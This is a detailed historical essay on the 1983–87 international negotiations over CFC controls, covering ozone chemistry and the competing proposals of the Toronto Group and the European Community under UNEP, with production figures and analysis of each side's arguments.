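# The European Community, the Toronto Group and the dispute over CFC controls, 1983–87

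## CFCs, the ozone layer and the talks that began in 1982

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial gases that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments first accepted binding international limits on them in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. From 1983 until that year, the industrial states that made most of the world's CFCs disagreed about what to do. The United States, Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden, which diplomats called the Toronto Group, wanted to ban CFCs from most spray cans and later sought deep cuts in all uses. The European Economic Community (the Community), led by Britain, France and Italy, wanted to cap factories' capacity to make CFCs and doubted that the science justified more. The two sides negotiated through the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and argued over the same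 chemistry.

### What CFCs are and what they were good for

A CFC molecule consists of carbon, fluorine and chlorine. The two most widely used CFCs were CFC-11 (CFCl₃) and CFC-12 (CF₂Cl₂). The numbers encode the molecule's composition, as Elrifi (1990) explains in *Protection of the Ozone Layer*. From right to left, the digits give the number of fluorine atoms, the number of hydrogen atoms plus one, and the number of carbon atoms minus one. The carbon digit is omitted when it is zero. CFC-12 therefore has two fluorine atoms, no hydrogen and one carbon atom, and chlorine fills the carbon's two remaining bonds.

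Industry took up CFCs because they were safe to handle. Earlier refrigerants were flammable, corrosive and sometimes fatal, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, but CFCs do not burn and are not poisonous. The American chemical company DuPont sold them as Freon, which had 15 percent of the refrigerant market by 1938. DuPont then found that the gas also worked well as a propellant, and by 1968 customers were buying 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year. Manufacturers also used CFCs to blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts.

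How quickly a CFC reaches the air depends on the product. A spray can releases its propellant at once, while a refrigerator or a slab of foam may hold the gas for years. Sprays took more than half of American CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1974, according to McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, which made them the first target for regulators. UNEP's *Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and its Impact* (1980) puts world production of the two gases in 1974 at about 851 kilotonnes (kt, thousands of tonnes) and releases at about 741 kt. By 1978 production had fallen to 709 kt. Most of the fall came from sprays, while the use of CFCs in foams was growing.

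### The hypothesis of 1974

The British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the open air in the early 1970s. Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* quotes his 1973 statement that their presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard", a judgement he later found to be wrong. In the same year F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, began to ask where the gases would end up. He recalled in The Scientist's *Atmospheric Chemistry* that the work started when Mario Molina joined his group as a postdoctoral researcher. They published their answer in June 1974.

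Scientists looked for anything that might remove CFCs from the lower atmosphere and found nothing important. The gases hardly dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out. They do not react with hydroxyl, the short-lived molecule that breaks down methane and many other gases. Sunlight near the ground does not break them down either. The amounts in the air roughly matched everything industry had ever made, as one would expect if nothing was destroying them. The inertness that made CFCs safe to use in kitchens also gave them time to drift up, over years and decades, into the stratosphere, where most of the ozone is.

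There the light is different. At heights of 20 to 40 km CFCs meet short-wave ultraviolet (about 175 to 220 nanometres) that the air below filters out, and this light breaks a chlorine atom off the molecule. The free chlorine then attacks ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms, in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the two reactions turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom acts as a catalyst, coming out of the second reaction unchanged and able to begin again. Elrifi cites an estimate of about 10,000 ozone molecules destroyed for each chlorine atom. Other reactions interrupt the cycle. Chlorine can take hydrogen from methane and form hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone, but hydroxyl can later release the chlorine. The destruction stops permanently only when the chlorine sinks back to the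 lower atmosphere and rain removes it.

To judge the size of the effect, Molina and Rowland compared chlorine with nitric oxide, which already regulated much of the ozone in the stratosphere. They calculated that if CFC production continued at its 1972 rate, CFCs would eventually supply chlorine atoms about as fast as natural sources supplied nitric oxide, and that the chlorine cycle could destroy ozone considerably faster than the nitrogen cycle. They based this on laboratory reaction rates and a simple model of vertical mixing, and nobody had yet observed a decline in ozone. They considered only reactions between gases and left out those on the surface of particles, which became important when chemists tried to explain the Antarctic ozone hole.

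Less ozone lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, especially UV-B. UNEP reported that its scientific committee expected UV-B in middle latitudes to rise by about 2 percent for each 1 percent of ozone lost. Surveys of light-skinned people in the United States linked each 1 percent increase in UV-B to about 2 percent more non-melanoma skin cancer. Multiplying these figures gives about 4 percent more such cancers for each 1 percent of ozone lost, though the committee called the epidemiological data limited. Experiments also showed harm to some crops and to the larvae of shrimp, crab and anchovy. The committee thought the effects on plants and ecosystems, which it knew least about, might prove the most serious.

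### Why delay was costly and one country could not act alone

Molina and Rowland estimated that CFC-11 and CFC-12 would survive in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. If a gas's average lifetime is τ years, the atmosphere loses roughly 1/τ of its stock each year. If emissions stay at E a year, the stock keeps rising until annual losses equal emissions, at a level of E × τ.

In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of CFC production. Assuming a lifetime of 100 years and emissions equal to production, a freeze on emissions would have let the stock rise to a hundred years' worth, twenty times the 1974 amount, before it levelled off. Molina and Rowland gave a range of 10 to 30 times. Natural loss came to only 5 percent of a year's emissions, so holding the concentration steady would have taken a cut of about 95 percent. Even after a complete stop, half the gas would still have been there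 some 70 years later, and foams and refrigerators would have gone on leaking in the meantime.

Waiting for proof also risked greater damage. The models of 1979 put the loss of total column ozone (all the ozone above a point on the ground) at about 2 percent so far and about 15 percent eventually if releases continued at the current rate. But the world's monitoring stations could not detect a man-made trend smaller than 3 to 6 percent. A government that waited to see the damage before acting would therefore let CFCs accumulate, and because they rise slowly, the loss would deepen for some time after anyone first measured it. This is a strong argument for acting early, though a much weaker one if the models are badly wrong, and in 1979 the committee's own members disagreed about how far to trust them.

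National action was also weak because CFCs last long enough for winds to spread them around the globe. A country that stops using them gets only a share of the benefit and remains exposed to everyone else's emissions. Elrifi describes this as a tragedy of the commons, in which the manufacturer keeps the gain from a cheap chemical and the whole world bears the harm. Production figures support his account. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, and McDonald shows that output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by companies that reported to the chemical industry's trade association fell from about 813 kt in 1974 to under 600 kt in 1982. By 1987 it was back at 806 kt, chiefly because of growth in other countries and other uses.

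### UNEP's working group

*The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* divides the history into a stage of domestic dispute in the 1970s, mostly in the United States, and a stage of international diplomacy in the 1980s. The diplomacy took place through UNEP, whose Governing Council, a committee of member governments, had set up a scientific committee on the ozone layer in 1977. In April 1980, according to UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985), the Council recommended that governments significantly reduce their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and that no one increase the capacity to produce them. The Toronto Group would later press for cuts in use, and the Community for a cap on production capacity.

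In May 1981 the Council created a working group of legal and technical experts to draft a treaty. The group first met in Stockholm in January 1982, with 24 states taking part and three more observing. Finland, Norway and Sweden brought a joint draft. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, told the experts that all the most reliable evidence pointed to continuing depletion unless governments took preventive action. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1982), the experts agreed that the extent of the threat was uncertain and that precaution was necessary anyway, but they disagreed on what precaution meant. Some thought the evidence already justified regulation, while others wanted to confine international work to better research. Bojkov, who attended for the World Meteorological Organization, described a wider range of views in *Ad Hoc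 Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1982), from support for a prohibition of CFCs to the view that no convention was necessary yet.

The group found a form of treaty that could accommodate both camps. A framework convention would contain general duties, such as research, monitoring and the exchange of information, while specific controls would go into separate texts that states could add or revise as knowledge changed. The lawyers then had to choose between annexes and protocols for these texts. The choice mattered politically because an annex is an integral part of a convention and binds every state that joins it, whereas a protocol binds only the states that choose to sign it. In April 1983 the Nordic countries presented their CFC controls as an annex. According to UNEP's *Report of the Working Group* (1983) on that session, a number of experts replied that such controls could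 only be a protocol, and some did not want to discuss them until the convention was finished. The protocol form prevailed, which made the convention easier to join but also let governments sign it without accepting any limit on CFCs.

In December 1982, delegates had a smaller but more fundamental dispute over the wording of the preamble. One delegation wanted it to say that measures should be based on "clear scientific and technical evidence". Another replied that existing controls were based on prediction rather than evidence. After long discussion, the first delegation offered to replace "evidence" with "considerations". UNEP's *Report of the Working Group* (1983) on the December session, which does not identify the speakers, also records a proposal to reverse the burden of proof, so that governments would need more evidence to relax protective measures than to adopt them.

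Fifty states sent experts or observers to at least one of the four sessions held between 1982 and January 1985, but only about a third attended all four. Most of those were industrial countries.

### The Community's place in the room

The Community was not a state, but it took part alongside some of its member states. UNEP's Council had opened the working group to experts from intergovernmental organisations as well as governments, according to *Legal provisions of COM(1981)734* (1981), a document from the European Commission, the Community's executive. On 19 January 1982, the day before the Stockholm meeting opened, the Community's Council of ministers authorised the Commission to negotiate. Four Community officials attended, as did experts from seven of the ten member states.

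The arrangement followed from the Community's internal law. The Community had adopted its own CFC rules in 1980 and 1982, so it held some of the powers that the treaty would affect, while its members kept others. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1984)549* (1984) concluded that no member state had authority over the whole subject, and that any that signed the convention without the Community would breach the Treaty of Rome. On that reading, a member government that favoured stricter controls could not legally join the Toronto Group's treaty by itself.

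Other governments were unsure whom they were dealing with. In December 1982 one delegation asked what competence an organisation like the Community had to act for states. The Soviet Union wanted the Community to sign only if a majority of its members did, and the United States proposed requiring at least one member to sign. The Commission rejected both conditions because they would give the Community "second-class status in international law", and it regarded the exact division of powers as a domestic question. It advised member governments to warn Washington that the Community would not sign without a satisfactory clause. In January 1985 the working group adopted wording that allowed the Community to take part only if at least one member state did. The Community's expert objected and reserved the right to raise the matter again at the diplomatic conference in Vienna.

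### The meetings, 1982–87

UNEP gives the dates up to March 1985. The dates for the second working group, which negotiated the protocol, come from UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) and its separate 1987 reports on the February and April sessions, each titled *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group*. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) gives the date of the final conference.

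- 20–28 January 1982, Stockholm: first session of the working group
- 10–17 December 1982, Geneva: second session, first part
- 11–15 April 1983, Geneva: second session, second part; the Nordic countries propose CFC controls
- 17–21 October 1983, Geneva: third session, first part
- 16–20 January 1984, Vienna: third session, second part
- 22–26 October 1984, Geneva: fourth session, first part
- 21–25 January 1985, Geneva: fourth session, second part
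- 18–22 March 1985, Vienna: diplomatic conference; governments adopt the Vienna Convention, without CFC controls
- 1–5 December 1986, Geneva: first session of the second working group
- 23–27 February 1987, Vienna: second session
- 27–30 April 1987, Geneva: third session
- 14–16 September 1987, Montreal: diplomatic conference; governments adopt the Montreal Protocol

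## What the Toronto Group proposed and why

Some members of UNEP's working group had already removed CFCs from most spray cans at home before the group began to discuss limits on the gases. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden followed, according to ACER's *Montreal Protocol*, a short history from a Canadian educational site. Canada's rules were narrower because they banned CFCs only in named products, while the American ban covered all sprays except those the United States judged essential.

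Sales figures give a rough measure of the effect. According to the Commission of the European Communities' *Some Observations on the Alternative Control Measures Proposed for Article 2* (1985), the companies that reported to the chemical industry's trade association sold 432 kt of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for sprays in 1976 and 212 kt in 1983, a fall of 51 percent. The Commission credited this mainly to action by the United States, Canada, the Scandinavian countries and the Community itself. The Community had only reduced its use in sprays, not banned it, so the bans do not account for the whole fall. Over the same years, sales for all other uses rose from 318 kt to 433 kt, offsetting about half of the fall. Tolba, UNEP's executive director, told the working group in January 1985 that total output had grown by about 7 percent between 1982 and 1983. Sprays contributed to that growth.

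### The Nordic annex

In April 1983, Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed a treaty to extend the bans to other countries. Under their text, in UNEP's *Draft Annex Concerning Measures to Control, Limit and Reduce the Use* (1983), governments would end the use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in spray cans, except where essential. They would also agree on measures that used the best practicable technology to limit emissions from foams, refrigeration and solvents, and would report how much CFC their countries produced and how much went into sprays.

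Sweden's expert argued that scientists generally expected CFCs to deplete the ozone layer, even though the calculated percentage of depletion kept changing. Countries that had cut their own use could see the benefit disappear as emissions grew in other countries or from other products. He added that industry would need considerable time to find and introduce substitutes in those other products. UNEP recorded that "essential" had deliberately been left undefined so that each government could apply the rule flexibly and tell the others what it had exempted. Each government would also choose its own date for ending the use of CFCs in sprays. This made the annex easy to sign, but a government could have complied by choosing a distant date and exempting many uses.

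### What other governments said in 1983

UNEP asked governments for written comments that summer. The British reply, in UNEP's September addendum to the *Draft Annex*, was the most hostile. Britain called the proposal "unnecessary and unsound", pointed out that UNEP's scientific committee had again lowered its estimate of ozone loss, and hoped the proposal would be withdrawn. It added that any eventual protocol should go no further than the Community's existing rules. Japan considered a legal obligation inappropriate because nobody had yet established that the ozone layer was changing, which substances were responsible or how they acted. Belgium worried mainly about trade, because a spray might be legal in one market and illegal in the next if each country drew up its own list of essential uses. Italy objected only to the timing and wanted any regulation of CFCs to wait until governments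 had signed the convention.

The Community's members did not all agree with Britain. Denmark thought the proposal very good and favoured adopting it. The Netherlands wanted governments to "gradually reduce" the use of CFCs in sprays on a schedule, instead of ending it by a single date. Outside the Community, Switzerland called the text a good basis for discussion but too strict. Thailand's environment board agreed with the text. Thailand had banned the import, manufacture and sale of CFCs for aerosol products in October 1981.

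Canada supported the aim but could not comply with the wording. Its rules still allowed CFCs in a few minor products, such as cooking-oil sprays, that would be hard to call essential. Canada asked for a choice between banning all but essential uses and banning a list of non-essential ones. It also refused to sign anything that controlled foams, refrigeration or solvents, because that would require significant changes to its domestic regulations that it did not then think justified. New Zealand accepted the rule on sprays but knew of no practicable way to limit emissions from foams or from refrigerators at the end of their lives.

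The United States replied on 13 October 1983, four days before the next session. Its reply changed the balance of the talks, because until then only the three Nordic countries had sponsored international controls. The American government wrote that much remained uncertain about ozone loss but that the risk to health and the environment justified some action. It also mentioned the climate, since CFCs trap heat and could change how ozone is distributed at different heights. It thought it prudent to act where action was cheapest. Most non-essential sprays had substitutes, so controlling them was "a reasonable first step", and the American ban of 1978 had proved a cost-effective way to reduce emissions.

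UNEP's October addendum sets out the conditions the United States attached to its support. The United States wanted a timetable, reporting rules and technical help for countries that needed it. It also wanted governments to be free to cut other uses of CFCs instead of sprays, provided the total reduction was at least as large. It rejected mandatory controls on other uses as inappropriate at that time.

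Canada and the United States backed the ban on sprays, which they had largely adopted already, and rejected the measures on foams, refrigeration and solvents, which would have required new regulation at home. Belgium took the opposite position on both.

### From annex to joint draft

At the October session the Nordic countries agreed to rewrite their annex as a protocol. Their experts consulted colleagues from 19 countries and loosened the controls on uses other than sprays, making some of those controls voluntary. Most experts who commented thought the revised draft was a sound basis for work. UNEP reported that France objected to discussing it at that session and questioned whether the group had the authority to consider it at all.

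At the next session, in Vienna in January 1984, the experts disagreed over the draft. One would not accept the phrase "phase out". Another said that the idea of an "essential use" did not fit his country's approach, which also took account of safety in making and transporting aerosols. A small drafting group tried to reconcile the views but produced three alternative versions of the main article. According to UNEP, the experts were about evenly divided on whether it was too early to write a protocol.

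Chile, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy and Britain proposed instead that companies follow an environmental code of conduct as a first step, while UNEP's scientific committee studied all the substances that might affect ozone and reported within either three or five years. They also urged governments to agree on further short-term precautionary measures, but did not specify them.

The joint draft of October 1984 removed much of the argument over wording by using numbers. Each country could either cut its use of CFCs in sprays to 60 percent of its peak within two years and 20 percent within four, or ban all but essential uses in sprays within four years and stop exporting non-essential CFC sprays within six. The first option suited countries that disliked the idea of an essential use, and the second let countries that already had bans keep them. The draft no longer included controls on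 foams, refrigeration and solvents, for which it called only for cooperation in research.

The peak-year baseline protected governments that had acted early from having to make the same effort twice. Suppose that two countries each used 100 units of CFC in sprays at their peak, and that one has since cut its use to 15 while the other still uses 90. A limit of 20 percent of peak use would require no further cut from the first country and a cut of 70 units from the second. A limit of 20 percent of current use would require the second country to go down to 18 units and the first to 3, which might not cover its essential sprays.

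### When the group formed and who belonged to it

The cover of UNEP's *Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1984) lists Canada, Norway, Sweden and the United States as the joint draft's authors. UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on Its Work at the First Part* (1984), which covers the session that discussed the draft, adds Finland, a sponsor of the original annex. By January 1985 Canada was speaking for six countries, which UNEP does not name. Switzerland, which had wanted binding CFC rules since 1983, is a plausible guess for the sixth.

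The date of the group's first meeting is also uncertain. ACER lists a 1983 meeting in Toronto among those that prepared the ozone agreement, but does not say who attended. UNEP's working group never met in Toronto, so this must have been a separate gathering. The five countries probably had no common programme by then, since Canada was still objecting to the Nordic text in September 1983 and the United States did not declare its support until mid-October. Their first joint proposal dates from October 1984, and UNEP's report of January 1985 records the Community's expert using the name "Toronto group". The five therefore seem more likely to have first met as an alliance in 1984 than in 1983, though like-minded officials may well have met earlier.

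### The four options of January 1985

In January 1985 the group widened the choice from two sets of controls to four. Each country would pick one, and the deadlines would run from the day the protocol took effect for that country. In the table, "peak" means the country's year of highest use before that day.

| Option | Within 2 years | Within 4 years | Within 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cut sprays by 80% | CFC use in sprays at most 60% of peak | At most 20% of peak | Use and exports in sprays together at most 20% of their peak |
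| 2. Ban sprays | No requirement | No CFCs in sprays, except essential uses | No exports of CFC sprays, except essential uses |
| 3. Cut sprays by 70% and cap capacity | CFC use in sprays at most 60% of peak; no increase in production capacity from the start | At most 30% of peak | Use and exports in sprays together at most 30% of peak use |
| 4. Cut all uses by 20% | No requirement | Total CFC use at most 80% of peak | No further requirement |

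Two of the options addressed earlier complaints. Option 3 included a cap on production capacity, the Community's preferred control. Option 4 built on the 1983 American idea that a country might cut other uses of CFCs instead of aerosols. This suited governments that did not want to single out aerosols, and one expert said his country could already meet Option 4.

Canada's expert described the four options as giving approximately equivalent protection, but the sales figures do not support him. Suppose that all the customers of the reporting companies formed a single country, with 1976 as its peak year for sprays. In 1983 its sprays used 49 percent as much CFC as in the peak year, so it would already have met the two-year limit of option 1. To reach the four-year limit, it would have had to cut a further 126 kt a year, from 212 kt to 86 kt. Option 4 would have required no cut because, as Tolba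 told the same session, output in 1983 was already 21 percent below its 1974 peak. It would still have restrained the country later, since it was the only option that limited the use of CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents. Options 1 and 2 would have brought a large cut within a few years but left those uses free to grow.

The Commission also found that the options worked badly in combination. Option 3 barred a country from expanding its factories but let it import without limit for uses other than sprays. Option 4 limited a country's own use but let it produce without limit for export. If some countries chose option 3 and others chose option 4, production could keep rising even though every government complied. This criticism of the design was sound, and it was separate from the Community's larger objection, a projection that growth in other uses would eventually outweigh any saving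 from sprays.

The Toronto Group also made no separate provision for developing countries, which would have had to meet the same limits as everyone else. In January another expert proposed exempting the CFCs that these countries produced for uses vital to them. Nobody opposed the idea in principle, but the working group ran out of time and left it to the diplomatic conference in Vienna. It also sent the conference the multi-option proposal and the Community's text as alternatives.

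### Why start with spray cans

The group's economic argument was that CFCs in most sprays could be replaced with hydrocarbons, which are cheap gases obtained from petroleum. An American study that the experts discussed in October 1984 found that the change had saved considerable sums in the United States, with no significant loss in safety or convenience, and that other countries could probably save in the same proportion. Hydrocarbons burn and CFCs do not, but the American expert said in January that worries about flammability had proved unwarranted. Canada's expert contrasted sprays with refrigeration and foam plastics, where alternatives existed but were costly. Because the risk from CFCs was uncertain, controls might prove unnecessary, and unnecessary controls would cost least if they applied to sprays.

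Some opponents used the same savings to argue against a protocol. One expert said that if substitutes saved so much money, market forces might reduce CFC use without one. Others replied that markets did not work so automatically and differed from country to country. Recent sales figures supported this reply, since sprays had used more CFC in 1983 than in 1982, years after the savings had become available. Price alone was not producing a steady decline.

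The group also argued that governments should act before the science was settled. The American expert conceded in January 1985 that the scientific uncertainties would probably last for several years, and asked what would follow if governments insisted on complete accuracy before doing anything. Recent model results suggested that ozone loss might not rise in step with chlorine. Past a critical concentration, it might become rapid, and it could not be reversed quickly. Cutting emissions from sprays would allow time for research, and governments could tighten or relax the controls when they knew more. Unnecessary controls would also do less harm than waiting too long, because countries would only have switched to a propellant that was often cheaper anyway, while delay would add gases to the air that stay there for about a century.

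Canada's expert is recorded as saying that a loss of only 2.5 percent of ozone could add 5 million skin cancer cases a year and 10,000 deaths. By the ratios that UNEP's scientific committee used, that loss would raise non-melanoma skin cancer cases by about 10 percent. Five million extra cases a year would then mean that 50 million people were already developing the disease every year, which is not believable. The argument for acting early does not depend on the figure, which either covered a much longer period or was written down wrongly.

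The group claimed that its proposal's main advantage over a cap on production capacity was speed. Factories could make far more CFCs than they were selling, so a cap at existing capacity would not reduce emissions until demand had grown to meet it. The group's limits on sprays would begin to apply after two years. In the single-country example above, option 1 would have kept about 1,260 kt of CFCs out of the air over ten years at full effect. That was about two years' sales at the 1983 rate, a useful delay but far from a solution. Canada's expert himself called the proposal a first step that governments would have to review.

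### Who would have to pay

The proposal would have required little change from most of the countries that wrote it. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had already restricted CFC sprays and could expect to meet at least one option with minor changes, while the Community would have to reorganise an industry that still relied on them. In January 1985 the Community's expert complained that the multi-option text was essentially a ban on CFCs in sprays and required no effort from its sponsors to limit production. Another expert said the largest producers needed to agree among themselves and that smaller ones should not try to impose their views. Manufacturers in the United States, meanwhile, complained that they carried the heavier burden because foreign competitors had escaped the US ban.

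The group answered that it was asking other countries to do only what some of its members had already done. When several experts protested in October 1984 that an 80 percent cut in four years was too fast and would add unnecessary costs, another replied that his own country had exceeded that rate without adverse effect. The American expert said openly that the choice of options would reward governments for what they had already done to reduce CFC use. The Canadian expert said every country that consumed CFCs shared responsibility for the damage.

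The Toronto Group's experience at home was good evidence that the cuts were technically possible, but weaker evidence that every country could make them on the same schedule. The American study warned that a timetable should give industry time to build up supplies of hydrocarbons pure enough for sprays, and one expert raised this point against the four-year deadline. The unequal burden mattered less if European manufacturers could expect to save money as American ones had, because the Community would then be giving up little beyond the cost of converting its plants.

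The group had less of an answer to this charge on foams, refrigeration and solvents. These uses were growing, and controlling them would have imposed new costs on the group's own members. The Nordic countries had tried to include them in 1983, but the United States and Canada had refused. Both had a reason, since substitutes were expensive or did not yet exist, but their refusal confined the group's proposal largely to aerosols, where most of its members had already cut their use of CFCs. The charge lost much of its force only when the United States offered to limit all its own uses as well. It made the offer in a text for the December 1986 session, UNEP's *Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1986), which would freeze total emissions and then reduce them.

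## What the European Community proposed and why

The Community, like the Toronto Group, asked other governments to adopt rules it already had. Its rules cut the use of CFCs in spray cans by 30 percent and stopped companies from adding capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12. In the UNEP talks it argued that only the limit on capacity could hold emissions down permanently, and that a ban on CFC sprays would help for only a few years.

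### The decisions of 1980 and 1982

Community policy began with a resolution of the Council of ministers on 30 May 1978, reproduced in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1979). The ministers declared that nobody could ignore the effects of CFCs on the ozone layer, told industry to look for alternatives, and called for a halt to growth in the capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12. That December the member states agreed that reducing use was also desirable as a precaution, and that they would seek the reduction mainly in sprays. They took this position to an international conference in Munich, which the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden also attended. The conference unanimously recommended a significant cut in CFC releases within a few years.

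West Germany then asked its partners to cut the use of CFCs in sprays to 30 percent below the 1975 level by the start of 1981. The Commission's draft of May 1979 kept the 30 percent cut but measured it from 1976 and moved the deadline to the end of 1981. The draft would also have frozen the capacity to make any CFC, but when the ministers reached agreement on 17 December 1979, they limited the freeze to CFC-11 and CFC-12. Four days later a British minister told Parliament that the Community had no other plans to reduce CFC production and use (Hansard, 1979).

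The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) required each member state to ensure that industry on its territory did not increase its capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12 and, by 31 December 1981, was using at least 30 percent less of the two gases to fill aerosol cans than in 1976.

Neither obligation was hard to meet. The European Commission (1980) reported to the ministers three months later that CFC sales for sprays had already fallen by 22.8 percent between 1976 and 1979. The industry therefore needed to cut only about another 13 kt. The freeze on capacity was even easier to meet at first, because producers had had more plant than they needed for some years and normally imported CFCs only when something went wrong at a factory.

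The Commission warned against cutting CFC use in sprays by much more than 30 percent. Filling cans with hydrocarbons instead required heavy spending on fire safety. A company in a built-up area might be unable to meet local regulations and have to move, pay another company to fill its cans or stop making aerosols. Small companies would find the change hardest. Chemical producers would also suffer, since sprays sold within the Community took 45 percent of their output and their plants were already underused. Sprays mattered more to European producers than to others. In 1978 they took 65 percent of CFC-11 and CFC-12 sales in the Community, but only 37 percent of the reporting companies' sales elsewhere, where the American ban was taking effect.

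The Commission also thought that waiting would do little harm. It cited a British calculation that stopping all emissions in 1983 instead of 1979 would raise the greatest loss of ozone only from 0.5 to 0.6 percent, and concluded that governments could reasonably accept a delay of five years. The calculation does not support that conclusion, because it assumed that all emissions would stop after a short delay, and no government was planning that. The Commission itself doubted that five years would be long enough to resolve the main problems with the models.

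By the end of 1981 the Community had beaten its target, with CFC sales for sprays 34 percent below their 1976 level. But sales for foams, refrigeration, solvents and other uses had risen by 40 percent over the same period, according to the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1982), and their share of the Community market had grown from 28 to 45 percent. The Commission called this increase serious but advised against changing policy, because forecasts of ozone loss had come down and the uncertainties were about as great as before.

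The ministers adopted a second decision in November 1982. It defined capacity precisely, required member states to help the Commission collect statistics, and committed them to cooperate in reducing losses of CFCs from foams, refrigeration and solvents. This commitment led to codes of practice for the three industries but did not limit the amount of CFCs they could use.

The second decision was weaker on sprays than the Commission had wanted. The Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1981) called for a ban on any increase in spray use above the 1981 level. The ministers adopted a text without this ban, which left only the older requirement of a 30 percent cut. The industry had cut its use by more than that, so it could have increased use by almost 8 kt and still complied. In February 1985 the Commission nevertheless assured other governments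 that spray use would not rise above the 1981 level. Sales did stay below that level from 1982 to 1984, though neither decision required this.

### How the Community defined capacity

A factory's output depends on how many days it runs and how often it stops for repairs, so a limit on capacity needs a rule for calculating what the factory could make. The rule is in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 15 November 1982 on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1982):

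Capacity in tonnes per year = output in 24 hours of continuous running × average number of days a year the plant can run safely with normal maintenance

The decision put the combined capacity of the Community's ten producers at 480,000 tonnes a year, or about 1,450 tonnes a day over an average of 332 working days. The total included every production line that was making CFC-11 or CFC-12 on 26 March 1980, even if it made them for only part of the year.

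The limit therefore applied to what the factories could make, and they were making much less. According to figures the European Commission (1985) gave the ministers, the producers made about 310 kt of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1983, using 65 percent of their capacity. They sold 216 kt within the Community and 91 kt outside it. The idle 35 percent of capacity could have supplied another 170 kt a year, more than all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that went into the Community's sprays in 1983 (114 kt).

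The freeze also left out CFC-113 and CFC-114, two ozone-damaging CFCs used mainly as solvents. Community production of these more than doubled, from 24 kt in 1976 to 54 kt in 1984, while production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell slightly, from 326 kt to 322 kt. Combined production of the four rose about 7 percent over eight years in which the Community described its policy as precautionary. The Commission's original 1979 draft, which covered all CFCs, would at least have limited the capacity to make the solvents.

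### What the Community offered other governments

In its *Recommendation for a Council decision* (1981), the Commission sought authority to negotiate and proposed that the treaty should aim to "limit and gradually reduce" emissions and be consistent with the policies the Community was developing. Its negotiators would therefore have had difficulty agreeing to anything stricter than Community law unless the ministers changed that law.

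In October 1984 the Community's expert submitted an alternative to the Toronto Group's joint draft. By February 1985 the Community's proposal consisted of one set of measures for every country:

- no increase in total capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12
- within two years, use of the two gases in sprays at no more than 70 percent of its level in a reference year, which for the Community was 1976
- cooperation to reduce emissions from refrigeration, foams and solvents
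- looser limits for developing countries, as far as their vital needs required
- freedom for any country to adopt stricter rules

The Community already complied with both numerical limits. It was not expanding its factories, and its spray use in 1983 was about 10 kt below the proposed ceiling. The reporting companies, including those in the United States, had together already cut their spray sales by about half, so a 30 percent cut would not have constrained them as a group. It would have affected only countries that had done little to reduce spray use.

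The Toronto Group's options would have restricted the Community more than its own cap. If 1976 was its peak year, an 80 percent cut in sprays would have required it to remove another 79 kt a year, a quarter of its factories' output. If nothing replaced those sales, the factories would have run at less than half of capacity. A 20 percent cut in all uses would have been easier at first, since the Community would have had to reduce its own use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by about 21 kt. But it would have immediately stopped growth in foams and refrigeration, which the Community's cap allowed to continue for years.

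### The paper of February 1985

The Commission of the European Communities set out its case most fully in a paper issued on 27 February 1985, less than three weeks before the diplomatic conference in Vienna. It called the Toronto Group's proposal "fundamentally unsound" because the proposal offered no protection in the medium or long term. It also considered the proposal unfair to business, since companies in different countries would trade under different restrictions.

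The argument began with the reporting companies' 1983 sales of 212 kt for sprays and 433 kt for all other uses. Sales for the other uses had grown by 4.5 percent a year since 1976. The Commission calculated that if spray sales stayed at their 1983 level and the other uses grew by only 3 percent a year, total output would reach 1,800 kt, about three times the 1983 figure, before 2030. The arithmetic is correct, and on these assumptions output would reach that level in about 2027.

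This mattered because of the critical chlorine concentration that the American expert had also warned about in January. The Commission cited UNEP's scientific committee for the view that total ozone would probably change little over the next few decades unless CFC production multiplied several times. Steady growth of 3 percent could eventually bring such an increase. On this reading, the danger came more from decades of growth than from present emissions, so governments should judge a control by whether it stopped growth.

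The Commission therefore argued that action on sprays alone would postpone the danger by only a few years. This conclusion holds only if spray use would otherwise have stayed at its 1983 level. In that case, a complete ban would have delayed the arrival at 1,800 kt by about four years. If spray use had instead grown at 3 percent along with everything else, a case for which the Commission also drew a curve, the delay would have been 13 or 14 years.

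It made a bolder claim, that in 50 years it would make little difference whether governments had reduced the use of CFCs in sprays, frozen it or let it return to its 1976 level. This is roughly right for the amount produced in a single year. If other uses grew by 3 percent a year, yearly output after 50 years would be about 1,900 kt with no sprays, 2,110 kt with sprays at their 1983 level and 2,330 kt with sprays at their 1976 level. But the CFCs that had accumulated in the air by then would also matter. Sprays at the 1983 level would have released 10,600 kt over the 50 years, more than 16 times the reporting companies' total sales in 1983.

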